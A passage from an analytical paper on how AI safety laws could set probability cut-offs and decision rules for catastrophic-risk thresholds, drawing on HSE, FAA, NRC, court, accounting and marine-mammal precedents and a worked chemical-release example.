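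HSE based the figure on a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, rather than on the costs of error. Parliament discussed the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided that, after improvements, it was just tolerable. HSE turned that political judgment into a general criterion, which it describes as a guideline rather than a rigid benchmark. It also warns that the criterion may not be valid for very different risks, such as floods from a burst dam or crushes in a sports stadium. An attack carried out with an AI model's help differs from the Canvey Island risk at least as much as those do, so the criterion may not be valid for it either.

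Subject to those reservations, the chemical release's annual probability of exceeding 50 casualties, 0.26%, is about 13 times HSE's limit. This overstates the gap, because HSE counts only deaths and the AI laws also count serious injuries. Even so, a regulator that followed HSE's example probably wouldn't dismiss 0.26% a year as too small to matter.

Exceeding the cut-off also has different consequences for HSE than under a frontier AI framework. Under HSE's approach, an operator must reduce an intolerable risk or, barring exceptional reasons, stop the activity that causes it. HSE also expects operators to keep lower risks as low as reasonably practicable, so the duty to manage a risk begins well below 1 in 5,000. A frontier AI framework imposes a duty to manage risks, not a ban. If HSE's figure applies to AI at all, it is better used as an upper limit for the cut-off than as the cut-off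 itself.

The criterion remains part of HSE's approach, though with limited force. HSE has moved the 2001 document to the National Archives and said in June 2025 that it was republishing the framework as webpages and did not intend to change its principles. HSE's page on how it regulates says that it still relies on the framework, but that the framework is not guidance for the companies it regulates. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, HSE's guidance for sites with major accident hazards, says that HSE's policy is not to enforce risk reduction where the only concern is the number of people an accident could harm at once.

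### Maximum probable loss in space launches

US space law is a closer model for turning vague statutory words into a number. A company that launches a rocket must carry insurance, or show that it could pay claims, up to the "maximum probable loss", the largest loss "reasonably expected" to result from the launch. Regulators count a loss to third parties as reasonably expected if its probability is at least 1 in 10 million, according to eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, the online text of the federal rules as of August 2026. For losses to government property and personnel, the cut-off is 1 in 100,000. New York's new AI office could perhaps define "foreseeable and material" in the same way.

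The launch regulation fixes the probability and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works out the size of the loss, whereas the AI laws fix the size of the loss and leave the probability open. Both approaches use the same curve, since a percentile rule and an exceedance rule are equivalent. The FAA (2021) told Congress in a report that its software draws this curve by simulating thousands of launch accidents, tracking where each fragment lands, and counting the casualties, which include both deaths and serious injuries, as in the AI laws. The probabilities of these accidents together give the chance of any given number of casualties or more. The area under the curve is the expected number of casualties, but the FAA doesn't use that average to set insurance because it gives "no indication of the potential for extreme loss".

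The FAA has traditionally valued each casualty at $3 million, which lets it express injuries and property damage in the same unit. The AI laws don't set a dollar value for a casualty.

A cut-off of 1 in 10 million is 2,000 times stricter than HSE's, although the figures aren't fully comparable because the first is per launch and HSE's is per year. The cost formula suggests a reason for the gap, since it gives a lower cut-off when a false alarm does less harm. A launch company that overestimates its losses pays for some extra insurance, and the rules cap the requirement at $500 million for third-party claims. A chemical plant that exceeds HSE's limit may have to close. Being covered by an AI law probably falls between the two, because a developer that has to build new safeguards would pay more than an insurance premium but lose much less than it would in a shutdown.

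The launch cut-offs may change. The 440 SpARC, an industry committee that advises the FAA, has reviewed the method for calculating maximum probable loss as part of proposed changes to the rules.

Such a low cut-off would be hard to apply to the chemical release. If the annual chance of a release is 1%, the toll with a 1 in 10 million chance of occurring is about 7,800 casualties, more people than most public buildings hold. That number depends almost entirely on assuming that the distribution has a lognormal tail. The FAA can support its estimates with the physics of falling debris and maps of where people live, but no comparable model exists for what an attacker would attempt with an AI model's help.

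## Rules based on the median or the mean

A developer that doesn't want to choose a cut-off can compare one central figure from its estimate, such as the median or the mean, with the threshold. For the chemical release, the median is 20 casualties and the mean is 53, so they fall on opposite sides of the threshold of 50.

### Why the median and the mean differ

If 1,000 releases followed the analysts' lognormal curve, they would cause about 53,000 casualties in total. The 26% of releases with more than 50 casualties would account for about 77% of that total, so the mean mostly reflects these high-casualty releases rather than the typical release that the median describes.

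For a lognormal quantity the mean is the median times e^(σ²/2), so as the interval widens and σ grows, the mean climbs faster and faster:

| 90% interval around a median of 20 | σ | Mean | Covered under the mean rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 63 | 0.70 | 26 | No |
| 2.5 to 160 | 1.26 | 44 | No |
| 2 to 200 | 1.40 | 53 | Yes |
| 1 to 400 | 1.82 | 105 | Yes |

The median rule excludes the release in every row. The mean rule gives different results in the second and third rows, although the exceedance probability rises only from 23% to 26%. The mean crosses 50 when the interval is about 2.2 to 185, so upper ends of 180 and 200 lead to different results, and few analysts could defend choosing 200 over 180.

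The mean rule gives a developer that wants the release off its list a reason to report narrow intervals and to do research that really narrows them. The median rule creates neither incentive, but it ignores how large the losses in the upper half of the distribution are. An attack with a 49% chance of causing 100,000 casualties and a 51% chance of causing none has a median of zero.

The median rule is sometimes the stricter of the two. If an attack on a building with 60 people inside has a 60% chance of harming all of them and otherwise harms nobody, the median number harmed is 60 and the mean is 36.

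Means have the practical advantage that analysts can add them. Suppose an attack hits ten sites, each with an independent 20% chance of 30 casualties. The mean is 6 per site and 60 in total. The median for each site is zero, so an analyst who added the medians would get zero, but the median for the whole attack is 60, which is also the most likely total (30 casualties at each of two sites).

### Unstable and infinite means

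A simulation can misestimate the mean even if everyone accepts the lognormal curve. Casualties per release have a standard deviation of about 132, so the average of 1,000 simulated releases has a standard error of about 4. About one in five simulations of that size would put the mean below the threshold of 50 and wrongly exclude the release. With 10,000 simulated releases, this error would be rare.

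More simulation doesn't help if the analysts have the wrong tail. Many harms may follow a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a toll falls by the same proportion each time the toll doubles. For tolls x above 50, a power law with exponent α gives

P(more than x) = P(more than 50) × (50/x)^α

The average of the tolls above 50 is then 50 × α/(α − 1), which grows without limit as α falls toward 1. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite.

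The next table keeps the lognormal curve up to 50 casualties and the 26% chance of exceeding 50, and changes only the tail above 50. The median stays at 20 and the 5th percentile at 2.

| Tail above 50 casualties | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 200 | 53 |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 149 | 51 |
| Power law, α = 1.2 | 195 | 89 |
| Power law, α = 1.1 | 221 | 153 |
| Power law, α = 1 | 256 | Infinite |

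The 90% intervals are similar enough that experts could easily disagree about which one is right, but the means range from just above the threshold to infinity. In the last row, the average of the simulated tolls would tend to keep rising as the analyst added more runs.

Real tolls have a maximum because the number of people is finite, but the mean then depends on where the analyst sets that maximum. With α = 1, the mean is 63 for a maximum of 1,000 casualties, 93 for a maximum of 10,000, and 152 for a maximum of a million.

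Positive correlation between the inputs can also raise the mean. The interval from 2 to 200 rests on the assumption that the four factors are independent, but an attacker skilled enough to release a large amount might also pick a crowded building. If each pair of factors has a correlation of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale, the mean rises from 53 to about 96, while the median stays at 20.

*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), a manual for US nuclear regulation, describes a similar error. In its example, a system fails only if two identical valves both fail. Analysts estimate both failure rates from the same data, so if one estimate is too low, the other is too. Treating the two estimates as independent understates the mean probability of system failure by a factor of 2.7.

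### The "more likely than not" test in federal courts

US federal courts have a test that resembles the median rule. A defendant sued in state court can often move the case to federal court if the amount in dispute exceeds a threshold of $75,000 in ordinary suits between citizens of different states, or $5 million in many class actions. The amount is often uncertain because the plaintiff may not have asked for a specific sum.

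Congress addressed this in 2011 with 28 U.S.C. 1446(c)(2)(B), which lets a case move to federal court if that court finds "by the preponderance of the evidence" that the amount exceeds the threshold, according to a New Jersey federal opinion on FindLaw. A 2014 California ruling, excerpted in Alexi's *Denton v. G4S Secure Solutions (USA) Inc*, equates that standard with "more likely than not". If a judge had a probability distribution for the amount, this would be the median rule, which has a 50% cut-off. Applied directly to casualties, it would exclude the chemical release.

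Courts don't necessarily apply the test to the amount the plaintiff will win. In *Robert B. Leflar v. Target Corporation* (Judge Stras, 2023), a shopper sued Target on behalf of Arkansas customers because he couldn't read a laptop's warranty before buying it. He asked only for court orders, not money. Target estimated that it had sold about $1.58 million of laptops and more than $5 million of televisions and accessories in the state over five years, and that complying with an order would cost more than $7.5 million. The trial court sent the case back to state court, but a federal appeals court told it to reconsider, partly because it had ignored the estimate of compliance costs.

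According to Stras, the trial court had to decide whether a fact finder "might legally conclude" that the case was worth more than $5 million, not whether the damages exceeded that sum. So Target had to show that the evidence favored its account of what was at stake, but not that an award above $5 million was probable. A suit with a 26% chance of such an award could qualify.

A judge who treated the chemical release the same way would consider whether the evidence shows that it could cause more than 50 casualties, and on the analysts' curve it clearly could. The comparison therefore supports the median rule less than it first appears to. "Preponderance of the evidence" sets how well a party must prove a fact, and that fact can itself be a possibility, such as "a foreseeable and material risk" in the AI laws.

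Other rulings address how to value an uncertain claim. The District of Delaware, quoting an appeals court, held that an open-ended claim should be measured by "a reasonable reading of the value of the rights being litigated", not by its low end. In *Ibarra v. Manheim Investments* (2015), the Ninth Circuit sent the case back because neither side had offered proof of the violation rate, an input to the disputed amount. For the chemical release, the equivalent would be evidence about inputs such as the number of people within reach.

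### Ranges of loss in accounting

Accountants have to turn a range of possible losses into one number in some cases, such as when a company expects to lose a lawsuit. Under the US standard, ASC 450-20, the company records a loss if it is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. If the estimate is a range, the company records the best figure within it. If no figure is better than any other, it records the low end and discloses how much more it might lose.

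The international standard, IAS 37, uses the midpoint when every point in a continuous range is equally likely. For a large number of similar obligations, such as warranty claims, it uses the expected value.

Suppose the analysts knew only that the release would cause between 2 and 200 casualties and had no reason to think any number in that range more likely than another. The American approach would give an estimate of 2 and the international approach an estimate of 101, which are on opposite sides of the threshold.

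The analysts know more than that, so neither fallback strictly applies. Another provision of IAS 37 fits better. For a single obligation, the most likely outcome may be the best estimate, but the company should choose a higher figure if the other possible outcomes are mostly higher. On the analysts' curve, the most likely toll is the median divided by e^(σ²), or about 3 casualties, and the chance of a higher toll is more than 90%. IAS 37 would therefore call for a figure above 3, though it doesn't specify how far above.

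Using the low end of a range is easier to defend in accounting than it would be under an AI law. A company that records too small a loss can add to it later, and investors can read about the possible extra loss in the meantime. A developer that classified the chemical release by its low end would leave the release out of the framework, and the AI laws don't require the developer to disclose the rest of the range.

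### Mean risk in nuclear regulation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the mean, but does not apply it as a mechanical test. A nuclear plant's owner can support a request to change the plant's licensed design or operation with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model of how accidents could happen and how often. *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, an NRC regulatory guide, sets limits on how much the change may raise the frequency of reactor core damage. The agency would not normally consider an increase of more than 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year. It considers somewhat smaller increases only if the plant's total frequency is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year.

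The agency developed those limits with means in mind, so they apply to means. Drouin and colleagues add that a mean is simple to use and reflects the model's uncertainties, though no single number captures a whole distribution. They cite a 1997 NRC staff paper, which found that the mean in a typical nuclear risk assessment falls between the 70th and 80th percentiles.

The chemical release fits that pattern, since its mean is at the 76th percentile. On a lognormal curve, the mean is σ/2 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale. The mean is at the 64th percentile when σ is 0.70 and at the 92nd when σ is 2.80. The mean rule is therefore more cautious than the median rule for lognormal estimates, and the difference grows with the uncertainty.

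The NRC describes the lines between its regions as "intentionally blurry" and reviews an application more closely as the results approach them. Drouin and colleagues divide applications into four groups:

- If the mean is about a tenth of the limit or less, a qualitative argument about uncertainty is generally enough.
- If the mean is within a factor of ten of the limit but not close to it, reviewers look harder at the analysis but probably don't audit it.
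- If the mean is slightly below or slightly above the limit, reviewers expect extra safety measures, examine the whole distribution and probably audit the model.
- If the mean is clearly above the limit, the application needs the most justification.

The mean normally determines an application's group. If the mean falls in the second group and the 95th percentile falls in the third, reviewers place the application in the second.

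When a result is near a limit, the owner can narrow the proposed change, refine the model, or add safeguards and monitoring. The NRC also wants the owner to test reasonable alternative assumptions that would make the result worse, and to show that the change generally stays in the same region.

Under a similar system for AI, a mean of either 44 or 53 for the chemical release would lead to a detailed review, because both are close to 50. The developer would have to test a power-law tail, for instance, and explain the resulting mean of 153. Only a mean of about 5 or less would get a light review.

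That flexibility depends on a regulator who reviews each case. Where plant owners approve their own changes, the NRC doesn't let them treat a limit as met if their results exceed it. They have to submit the case for review. AI developers classify their own risks, so they are closer to these plant owners than to an applicant with a reviewer. If the NRC's practice is a guide, a developer with a mean of 53 shouldn't decide on its own that the risk is below a threshold of 50.

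Nuclear regulators take the mean of an uncertain frequency rather than of a casualty count. Suppose the developer's analysts think that the annual chance of a release with more than 50 casualties is either 0.02% or 0.5%, and that the two are equally likely. The mean, 0.26%, is their overall probability of such a release. NRC practice therefore supports comparing a mean probability with a cut-off, but offers less support for comparing a mean casualty count with 50. Averaging probabilities also avoids infinite means, since a probability can't exceed 1.

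### Expected cyber harm and the $1 billion threshold

Some AI researchers prefer to average the harm. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares an expected harm with the $1 billion figure in SB 53. It calls for AI companies to adopt common minimum thresholds for dangerous capabilities in place of each company's own thresholds, which outsiders can't easily compare.

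For each type of attack, their model multiplies three numbers:

expected annual harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divide it among ten types of attack. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts, a 10% success rate and a loss of $10,000 per success, which comes to $80 billion. They assume that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, would lead to 20% more phishing attempts and that 12% of the extra attempts would succeed, adding $19.2 billion in losses. Over all ten types, the model would add $67.9 billion a year if anyone could use it through a public API, an online interface for software developers.

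The researchers then adjust the total for how the company releases the model. They assume that open weights, which anyone can download and modify, double the harm. A trusted API, which only vetted customers can use, cuts it to between 0.1% and 9% of the public figure, depending on the type of attacker.

| Release condition | Added harm per year, $100 billion baseline | $500 billion baseline | $1 trillion baseline |
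|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public API | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| API with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Trusted API | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The first three conditions exceed $1 billion at every baseline, and the last two stay below it. The trusted-API figure varies tenfold with the baseline but never crosses $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues still call that result sensitive to calibration, because it is within a factor of two of $1 billion at the highest baseline and depends on percentages they chose themselves. They assume, for instance, that vetting leaves 0.9% of the harm from large-scale ransomware and data theft. If it left 2%, the total at the highest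 baseline would be about $1.03 billion.

The public-API result could be off by much more without changing the conclusion. The model doesn't account for AI that helps defenders, but even if defenders prevented all the added phishing, common malware and other high-volume crime, about $18 billion would remain.

The main problem with comparing the $67.9 billion to the law's threshold is that it is a yearly total over a huge number of attacks, while SB 53 applies to a single incident. About 73% of the total comes from high-volume crime in which no single attack does damage anywhere near $1 billion. The baseline also counts spending on cyber defense, which isn't property damage. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge both mismatches. They use $1 billion only as an order-of-magnitude reference and don't claim that crossing it means crossing SB 53's threshold.

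They also do not use the dollar estimate to trigger safeguards. Their proposed trigger for cyber risk is whether a model can ever complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network within a fixed computing budget. They use the same formula for biological attacks, with casualties in place of dollars, but do not fill in the numbers because there are almost no past attacks to learn from. Their threshold for automated AI research depends on the speed of AI progress, not on harm.

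The cyber inputs also allow a rough estimate under the exceedance reading, which uses the chance of a single incident causing more than $1 billion in harm. Only two of the ten attack types average more than that: disruption of critical infrastructure, at $3 billion, and national-scale strategic compromise, at $10 billion. With a public API, the model adds about 0.0026 successful attacks of these two types per year, or about a 0.26% annual chance of one. These attacks account for about $10 million of the $67.9 billion.

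That 0.26% assumes that every attack does the average damage for its type. The model also adds 0.35 successful supply-chain attacks a year, with an average harm of $500 million. If their damage were as spread out as the casualties from the chemical release, about 12% of them would exceed $1 billion, which would add another 4 percentage points to the annual chance. Anterola and colleagues don't estimate that spread. A mean rule accounts for the spread only through its effect on the mean, but here the spread would make a catastrophic incident about 16 times as likely.

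## Rules based on the upper or lower end of the interval

A developer can also compare one end of the uncertainty interval with the threshold. Under the upper-end rule, the developer covers a risk if the 95th percentile of the casualty estimate is above 50. Under the lower-end rule, the developer covers the risk only if the 5th percentile is above 50. A developer using the upper-end rule therefore covers every risk whose interval straddles the threshold, including the chemical release with its interval from 2 to 200, while one using the lower-end rule covers none of them.

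These are exceedance rules with cut-offs of 5% and 95%, and they make sense only for conditional severity.

### Guard bands

Testing laboratories have the same problem when a measurement is close to a legal limit. *Evaluation of measurement data* (International Organization of Legal Metrology, 2012), the international guide also known as JCGM 106, defines a decision rule as a documented rule for how to account for measurement uncertainty when accepting or rejecting an item. The frontier AI laws have no such rule. Many published test standards don't have one either, and many don't even mention uncertainty, according to *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), a guide from UKAS, which accredits British laboratories. A laboratory that tests against a standard without a decision rule has to agree on one with its customer.

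The simplest rule is to pass an item if its measured value is within the limit. JCGM 106 calls this simple acceptance, or shared risk, because the producer and the user agree to share the consequences of wrong decisions. If the measured value is at the limit, the chance of a wrong decision is about 50%. Under guarded acceptance, an item passes only if its measured value is inside the limit by at least a set margin, called the guard band. Under guarded rejection, an item fails only if its measured value is beyond the limit by at least that margin.

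For an AI developer, passing an item corresponds to leaving a risk out of the framework. The median rule then corresponds to simple acceptance, the upper-end rule to guarded acceptance, and the lower-end rule to guarded rejection.

Laboratories usually subtract the guard band from the limit. That doesn't work for the chemical release, whose upper end is 180 casualties above its median, because 50 minus 180 is a negative number. Lognormal uncertainty is symmetric in ratios, so the analyst has to divide instead:

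95th percentile = median × e^(1.645 × 1.40) = median × 10

The exceedance probability is at or below 5% only if the 95th percentile is no higher than 50, which requires a median no higher than 5. The guard band therefore runs from 5 to 50, and the developer in effect works to a limit of 5 casualties instead of 50. The release's median of 20 is inside the guard band, so the developer covers the release. Under the lower-end rule, the working limit rises to 500, and the developer covers the release only if its median is above that.

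Both working limits depend on how uncertain the estimate is:

| 90% interval around the median | Upper-end rule covers medians above | Lower-end rule covers medians above |
|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 2 | 25 | 100 |
| Within a factor of 3.2 | 16 | 160 |
| Within a factor of 10 | 5 | 500 |
| Within a factor of 100 | 0.5 | 5,000 |

OIML calls the chance of passing a bad item the consumer's risk, because consumers often bear the cost, and the chance of failing a good item the producer's risk. Moving the working limit lowers one of these risks and raises the other. In the AI case, the public corresponds to the consumer and the developer to the producer, so the upper-end rule lowers the public's risk and raises the developer's, while the lower-end rule does the reverse. "Shared risk" is a poor name for the median rule here because the public never agreed to share the risk.

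Guarded rejection is meant to ensure that someone exceeded a limit before an authority acts against them. JCGM 106 gives the example of a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. An officer who wants to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h should write a ticket only at about 107 km/h or more. The same reasoning could suit a regulator who wants to penalize a developer for leaving a risk out of its framework. It doesn't suit the developer's own decision to leave the risk out, because being covered is not a punishment. A factor of 10 is also a much larger uncertainty than 2%. A regulator that needed 95% confidence could penalize the omission of a release only if the release's median estimate was above 500, so it would rarely be able to act.

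UKAS describes two ways to avoid relying on a poor measurement. A rule can cap the uncertainty, so that a vehicle passes a 2,200 kg weight limit only if its measured weight is below the limit and the uncertainty is no more than 100 kg. Or it can have a third outcome, "retest", for results in between. A developer could likewise leave out releases with medians below 5, cover those above 500, and study the rest. But the AI laws have no pending category, so the developer would still have to decide how to treat a risk during the study.

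### How "reasonable assurance" became the 20th percentile

US conservation law provides an example of turning a vague statutory phrase into a percentile. In 1994 Congress amended the Marine Mammal Protection Act to require an estimate, for each marine mammal population, of how many animals human activity can remove each year while still allowing the population to reach or stay at its optimum level. This number is the product of a minimum population estimate, half the population's maximum growth rate, and a recovery factor between 0.1 and 1. The minimum estimate has to provide "reasonable assurance" that the population is at least that large, but Congress didn't specify a percentile.

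The cautious end of the interval here is the lower one, because overestimating the number of animals would allow too many deaths. *U.S. Marine Mammal Stock Assessments* (Barlow, Swartz and colleagues, 1995) describes how the National Marine Fisheries Service chose its percentile. The agency first proposed the 2.5th percentile, the lower end of a 95% interval, combined with a recovery factor of 0.5 for populations of unknown status. Simulations showed that this percentile was lower than necessary.

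At a workshop in La Jolla, California, in June 1994, government scientists settled on two targets that a percentile had to meet. A population should have a 95% chance of being within its optimum range after 100 years. A population that started at the bottom of that range, 60% of what its habitat could support, should have a 95% chance of still being within it after 20 years.

Paul Wade, a biologist at the agency, used simulations to find a percentile that met both targets. He simulated a population that grew by up to 4% a year for whales and dolphins or 12% for seals. At regular intervals, the program estimated the population with a random error, calculated the allowed number of deaths from that estimate, and removed that number of animals on average. Wade ran each trial 1,000 times, with survey errors (measured as the standard deviation divided by the estimate) from 20% to 80%. The 20th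 percentile was enough to meet the targets in every trial. Those trials assumed unbiased data, so he ran others with hidden problems, such as deaths undercounted by as much as half. A recovery factor of 0.5 eventually proved sufficient to deal with these problems.

So a 95% chance of reaching the goal didn't require 95% confidence in each estimate. One likely reason is that the agency repeats its surveys, which limits how long an overestimate can do damage.

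The cautious end of a casualty estimate is the upper one, so the equivalent of the 20th percentile is the 80th. For the chemical release, the 80th percentile is about 65 casualties. A developer using that percentile would still cover the release, but the working limit for the median would be about 15 rather than 5. The equivalent of the agency's original proposal is the 97.5th percentile, which would put the working limit at about 3.

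A regulator could follow the same steps for AI by choosing a goal, such as leaving out no more than one in twenty incidents that would exceed the threshold, and then testing which percentiles meet it. But Wade had an accepted model of how animal populations grow, and there is no such model for AI-assisted attacks. A later survey also can't undo a catastrophe that was left out of a framework.

*Guidelines for Preparing Stock Assessment Reports* (Bettridge 2023) sets out the agency's current guidelines, which keep the 20th percentile. From the ninth year after a survey, or sooner for some populations, the agency has to adjust the minimum estimate for changes since the survey. If it cannot do so reliably, it treats the minimum as unknown and calculates no limit, which it distinguishes from a limit of zero. Participants in the 1994 workshop had wanted a stricter rule, under which the limit would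 fall by 20% a year once the estimate was more than five years old and reach zero after ten.

The percentile is still disputed three decades later. The Alaska Department of Fish and Game (2025) argued that the minimum estimate constrains activities unnecessarily and that managers should use the "best population size", in effect a central estimate. A bill drafted by Representative Nick Begich of Alaska (U.S. House of Representatives, *Discussion Draft*, 2025) would keep the words "reasonable assurance" but treat the minimum as unknown unless survey data were adequate for the population's whole range. It would also remove the recovery factor, which would double the limit for a population with a factor of 0.5 and multiply it by ten for an endangered one with a factor of 0.1.

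### Upper percentiles and upper limits on the mean

A "95% upper limit" can be a limit on an average rather than the 95th percentile of outcomes. At hazardous waste sites, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommends using a 95% upper confidence limit on the mean concentration of a chemical. Assessors average their samples and add an allowance for the chance that the samples understate the contamination. According to EPA's *Supplemental Guidance to RAGS* (1992), the purpose is to be reasonably confident that they haven't underestimated the site's true average. The limit doesn't describe how high the concentration could be at any one spot, and EPA (2015), in a technical guide to its statistical software, warns against comparing individual results with it.

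The allowance shrinks as the number of samples grows. Suppose the analysts had records of 100 releases like the invented one, with an average of 53 casualties and a standard deviation of 132. The standard error of the mean would be about 13, and the 95% upper limit on the mean would be roughly

53 + 1.645 × 13 ≈ 75

With 10,000 records, the limit would be about 55. The 95th percentile of the tolls themselves would stay near 200 however many records there were, because some releases do cause tolls that high.

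Confusing the upper limit on the mean with the 95th percentile wouldn't matter for this release, since both are above 50. But if the interval were 6 to 63, with 100 records, the 95th percentile would be 63 and the upper limit on the mean would be about 29. A developer that used the limit on the mean by mistake would then leave the release out.

These calculations assume the average follows a bell curve, which is only roughly true for such lopsided data. In a technical paper, EPA noted doubts about how well a widely used formula for the confidence limit on a lognormal mean performs, and EPA's *Calculating Upper Confidence Limits for Exposure Point Concentrations at Hazardous Waste Sites* (2002) provides alternatives.

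An average makes sense for a contaminated site because someone who spends years there is exposed to roughly the average level. The AI laws apply to a single incident, so a developer that wants a cautious estimate of the incident's toll needs a percentile of outcomes. An upper limit on the mean is a cautious version of the mean rule and has the same drawbacks for this purpose.

### When analysts know very little

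The upper-end rule covers more scenarios when analysts are less certain. Suppose they estimate a median of 1 casualty for a new kind of attack but could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way. The upper end is 100, so the developer has to cover an attack that would probably hurt one person or nobody and has only an 8% chance of exceeding the threshold. Estimates for attacks that have never happened may often be this uncertain. A developer that applied the rule consistently could have to cover almost every scenario its staff could think of, which would leave less time for the most dangerous ones.

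The lower-end rule errs in the opposite direction. With the same uncertainty and a median of 4,000 casualties, the interval runs from 40 to 400,000. The lower end is below the threshold of 50, so the developer can leave out an attack that has a 94% chance of exceeding it. A few estimates are high enough to pass even this test, such as the yearly cyber harm that Anterola and colleagues calculated for a public API.

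Defenders of the upper-end rule can reply that it rewards better evidence. If analysts could narrow the uncertainty about the new attack from a factor of 100 to a factor of 40, the upper end would fall to 40 and the developer could drop the attack from its framework. Under the lower-end rule, the developer benefits from not doing the study. Barlow and colleagues count the incentive to gather better evidence among the advantages of the marine mammal method. Under the formula in Bettridge, an estimate of 1,000 dolphins gives a minimum of 553 if the survey error is 80% and 846 if it is 20%. With the default growth rate and a recovery factor of 0.5, the better survey raises the yearly limit from 5.5 deaths to 8.5, so the fishing industry has a reason to want good surveys.

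The reply is a good one, but research can't always narrow an interval enough. For the chemical release, the interval would have to shrink to between 8 and 50. Some of the spread comes from things that vary between releases, such as how many people are in the building that day. If that variation alone amounts to a factor of 3 either way, the upper end can't fall below 60 while the median stays at 20, and the developer has to cover the release no matter how much it learns.

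As under the mean rule, a developer can get the reward just by reporting a narrower interval. In the marine mammal program, government scientists calculate the percentile, and regional review groups and the public can comment on it. An upper-end rule for AI would need a similar outside check on the width of developers' intervals.

### Stacking cautious inputs

An analyst who uses a cautious value for every input will get an estimate far more cautious than any of them. Suppose a toll is the product of three independent, equally uncertain lognormal factors, and each is set at its 95th percentile, which is 1.645 standard deviations above its median on the logarithmic scale. The logarithms add, so the logarithm of the toll is 3 × 1.645 = 4.94 single-factor standard deviations above its median. But its standard deviation is only √3 = 1.73 times that of one factor, because independent errors partly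 cancel out. The estimate is therefore 4.94/1.73 = 2.85 standard deviations above the median, which is about the 99.8th percentile.

| Number of factors, each at its 95th percentile | Percentile of the product | Chance of a higher toll |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 5% |
| 2 | 99th | 1% |
| 3 | 99.8th | 0.2% |
| 4 | 99.95th | 0.05% |

The chemical release has four factors. Multiplying their 95th percentiles gives a toll of 2,000, ten times the true upper end of 200. For a developer using this method, the working limit on the median would be half a casualty, so the method would cover any release likely to hurt even one person. To get the 95th percentile of the product, the analyst would have to set each factor at about its 79th percentile or simulate the whole distribution. Simulation is safer because the right setting depends on the number of factors and how they are related. If all four always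 rose and fell together, multiplying their 95th percentiles would be correct.

The fisheries agency's first proposal made a similar mistake by pairing a very low percentile with a recovery factor that was also meant to be cautious. In simulations by another biologist, Taylor, nearly all the populations ended up well above the target level. The workshop concluded that it had to evaluate the parts of the formula together. It used the percentile to account for random survey error and the recovery factor for bias.

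### Safety margins in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already requires something like a guard band. Developers can sign this voluntary code as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must define criteria for when a serious risk is acceptable and apply them with a "safety margin". The margin has to be appropriate for the risk and take account of uncertainty in three areas:

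- the sources of the risk, such as a model that becomes more capable after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, such as tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, or a poor record for similar assessments;
- the safeguards, which someone might get around or switch off.

The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, or a percentile or probability from which a developer could calculate it. Its criteria are mostly tiers of model capability rather than casualty counts. Suppose a developer considers a model to have reached a dangerous tier when it scores 80% on some test. With a safety margin, the developer might act at 70%, which would be guarded acceptance in the sense of JCGM 106. But the Code gives no basis for choosing 70% rather than 79% or 40%.

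Calculating a guard band requires a numerical uncertainty, which signatories don't have to produce. Measure 3.4 requires them to estimate the probability and severity of the harm, but they can do so in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". A developer that uses words could instead raise the rating by one level to be safe, but the size of that step would depend on how it had defined the levels.

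The list of uncertainties could also lead some developers to add a separate allowance for each one, and developers with quite different margins could all describe them as appropriate. A developer that made a single 95% allowance for all three areas together would be at the 95th percentile, while one that made a 95% allowance for each area could end up near the 99.8th if the three uncertainties were independent and equally large.

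The margin also serves a different purpose from a rule for classifying risks under the US state laws. Signatories identify their risks in an earlier step and use the margin to decide whether each risk is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, they can't go ahead with the model until they have reduced that risk. This is a more serious consequence than being covered by a US framework, so a margin that made sense under the Code might be too small for deciding what a framework should cover.

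Measure 7.2 requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office details of their margins before they put a model on the market. The Code doesn't tell developers how large a margin to choose, but the European Commission could use these details to compare the margins that different developers use for similar risks.

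## Precautionary defaults and the burden of proof

A precautionary default presumes that a risk is above the threshold unless evidence rules that out. Unlike rules based on a percentile, a mean or an exceedance probability, it can work without an estimate. It covers the chemical release because the evidence does not rule out more than 50 casualties. It also covers an attack that nobody has studied, because there is no evidence either way.

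Whoever writes a default has to decide what triggers it, what evidence rebuts it, how strong that evidence must be, and who must produce it. Without a trigger, a developer would have to rule out mass casualties from every use of its model, including ordinary ones such as tax advice. SB 53's list of incidents limits what the developer must rule out, and a developer could limit it further by applying the default only when a model reaches a set score on a test of, say, chemistry troubleshooting. Rebuttal evidence can be about the model, such as tests showing that it can't give the necessary help, or about the incident, such as proof that the building under attack holds only 40 people.

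Lawyers divide the burden of proof into a burden of production, which is the duty to bring evidence, and a burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A precautionary default puts both on the developer. That makes sense for the burden of production, because the developer has the model, the test results and the usage records. The burden of persuasion is more awkward, because AI developers classify their own risks and have only themselves to persuade unless someone else reviews the decision.

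### What it takes to rule a harm out

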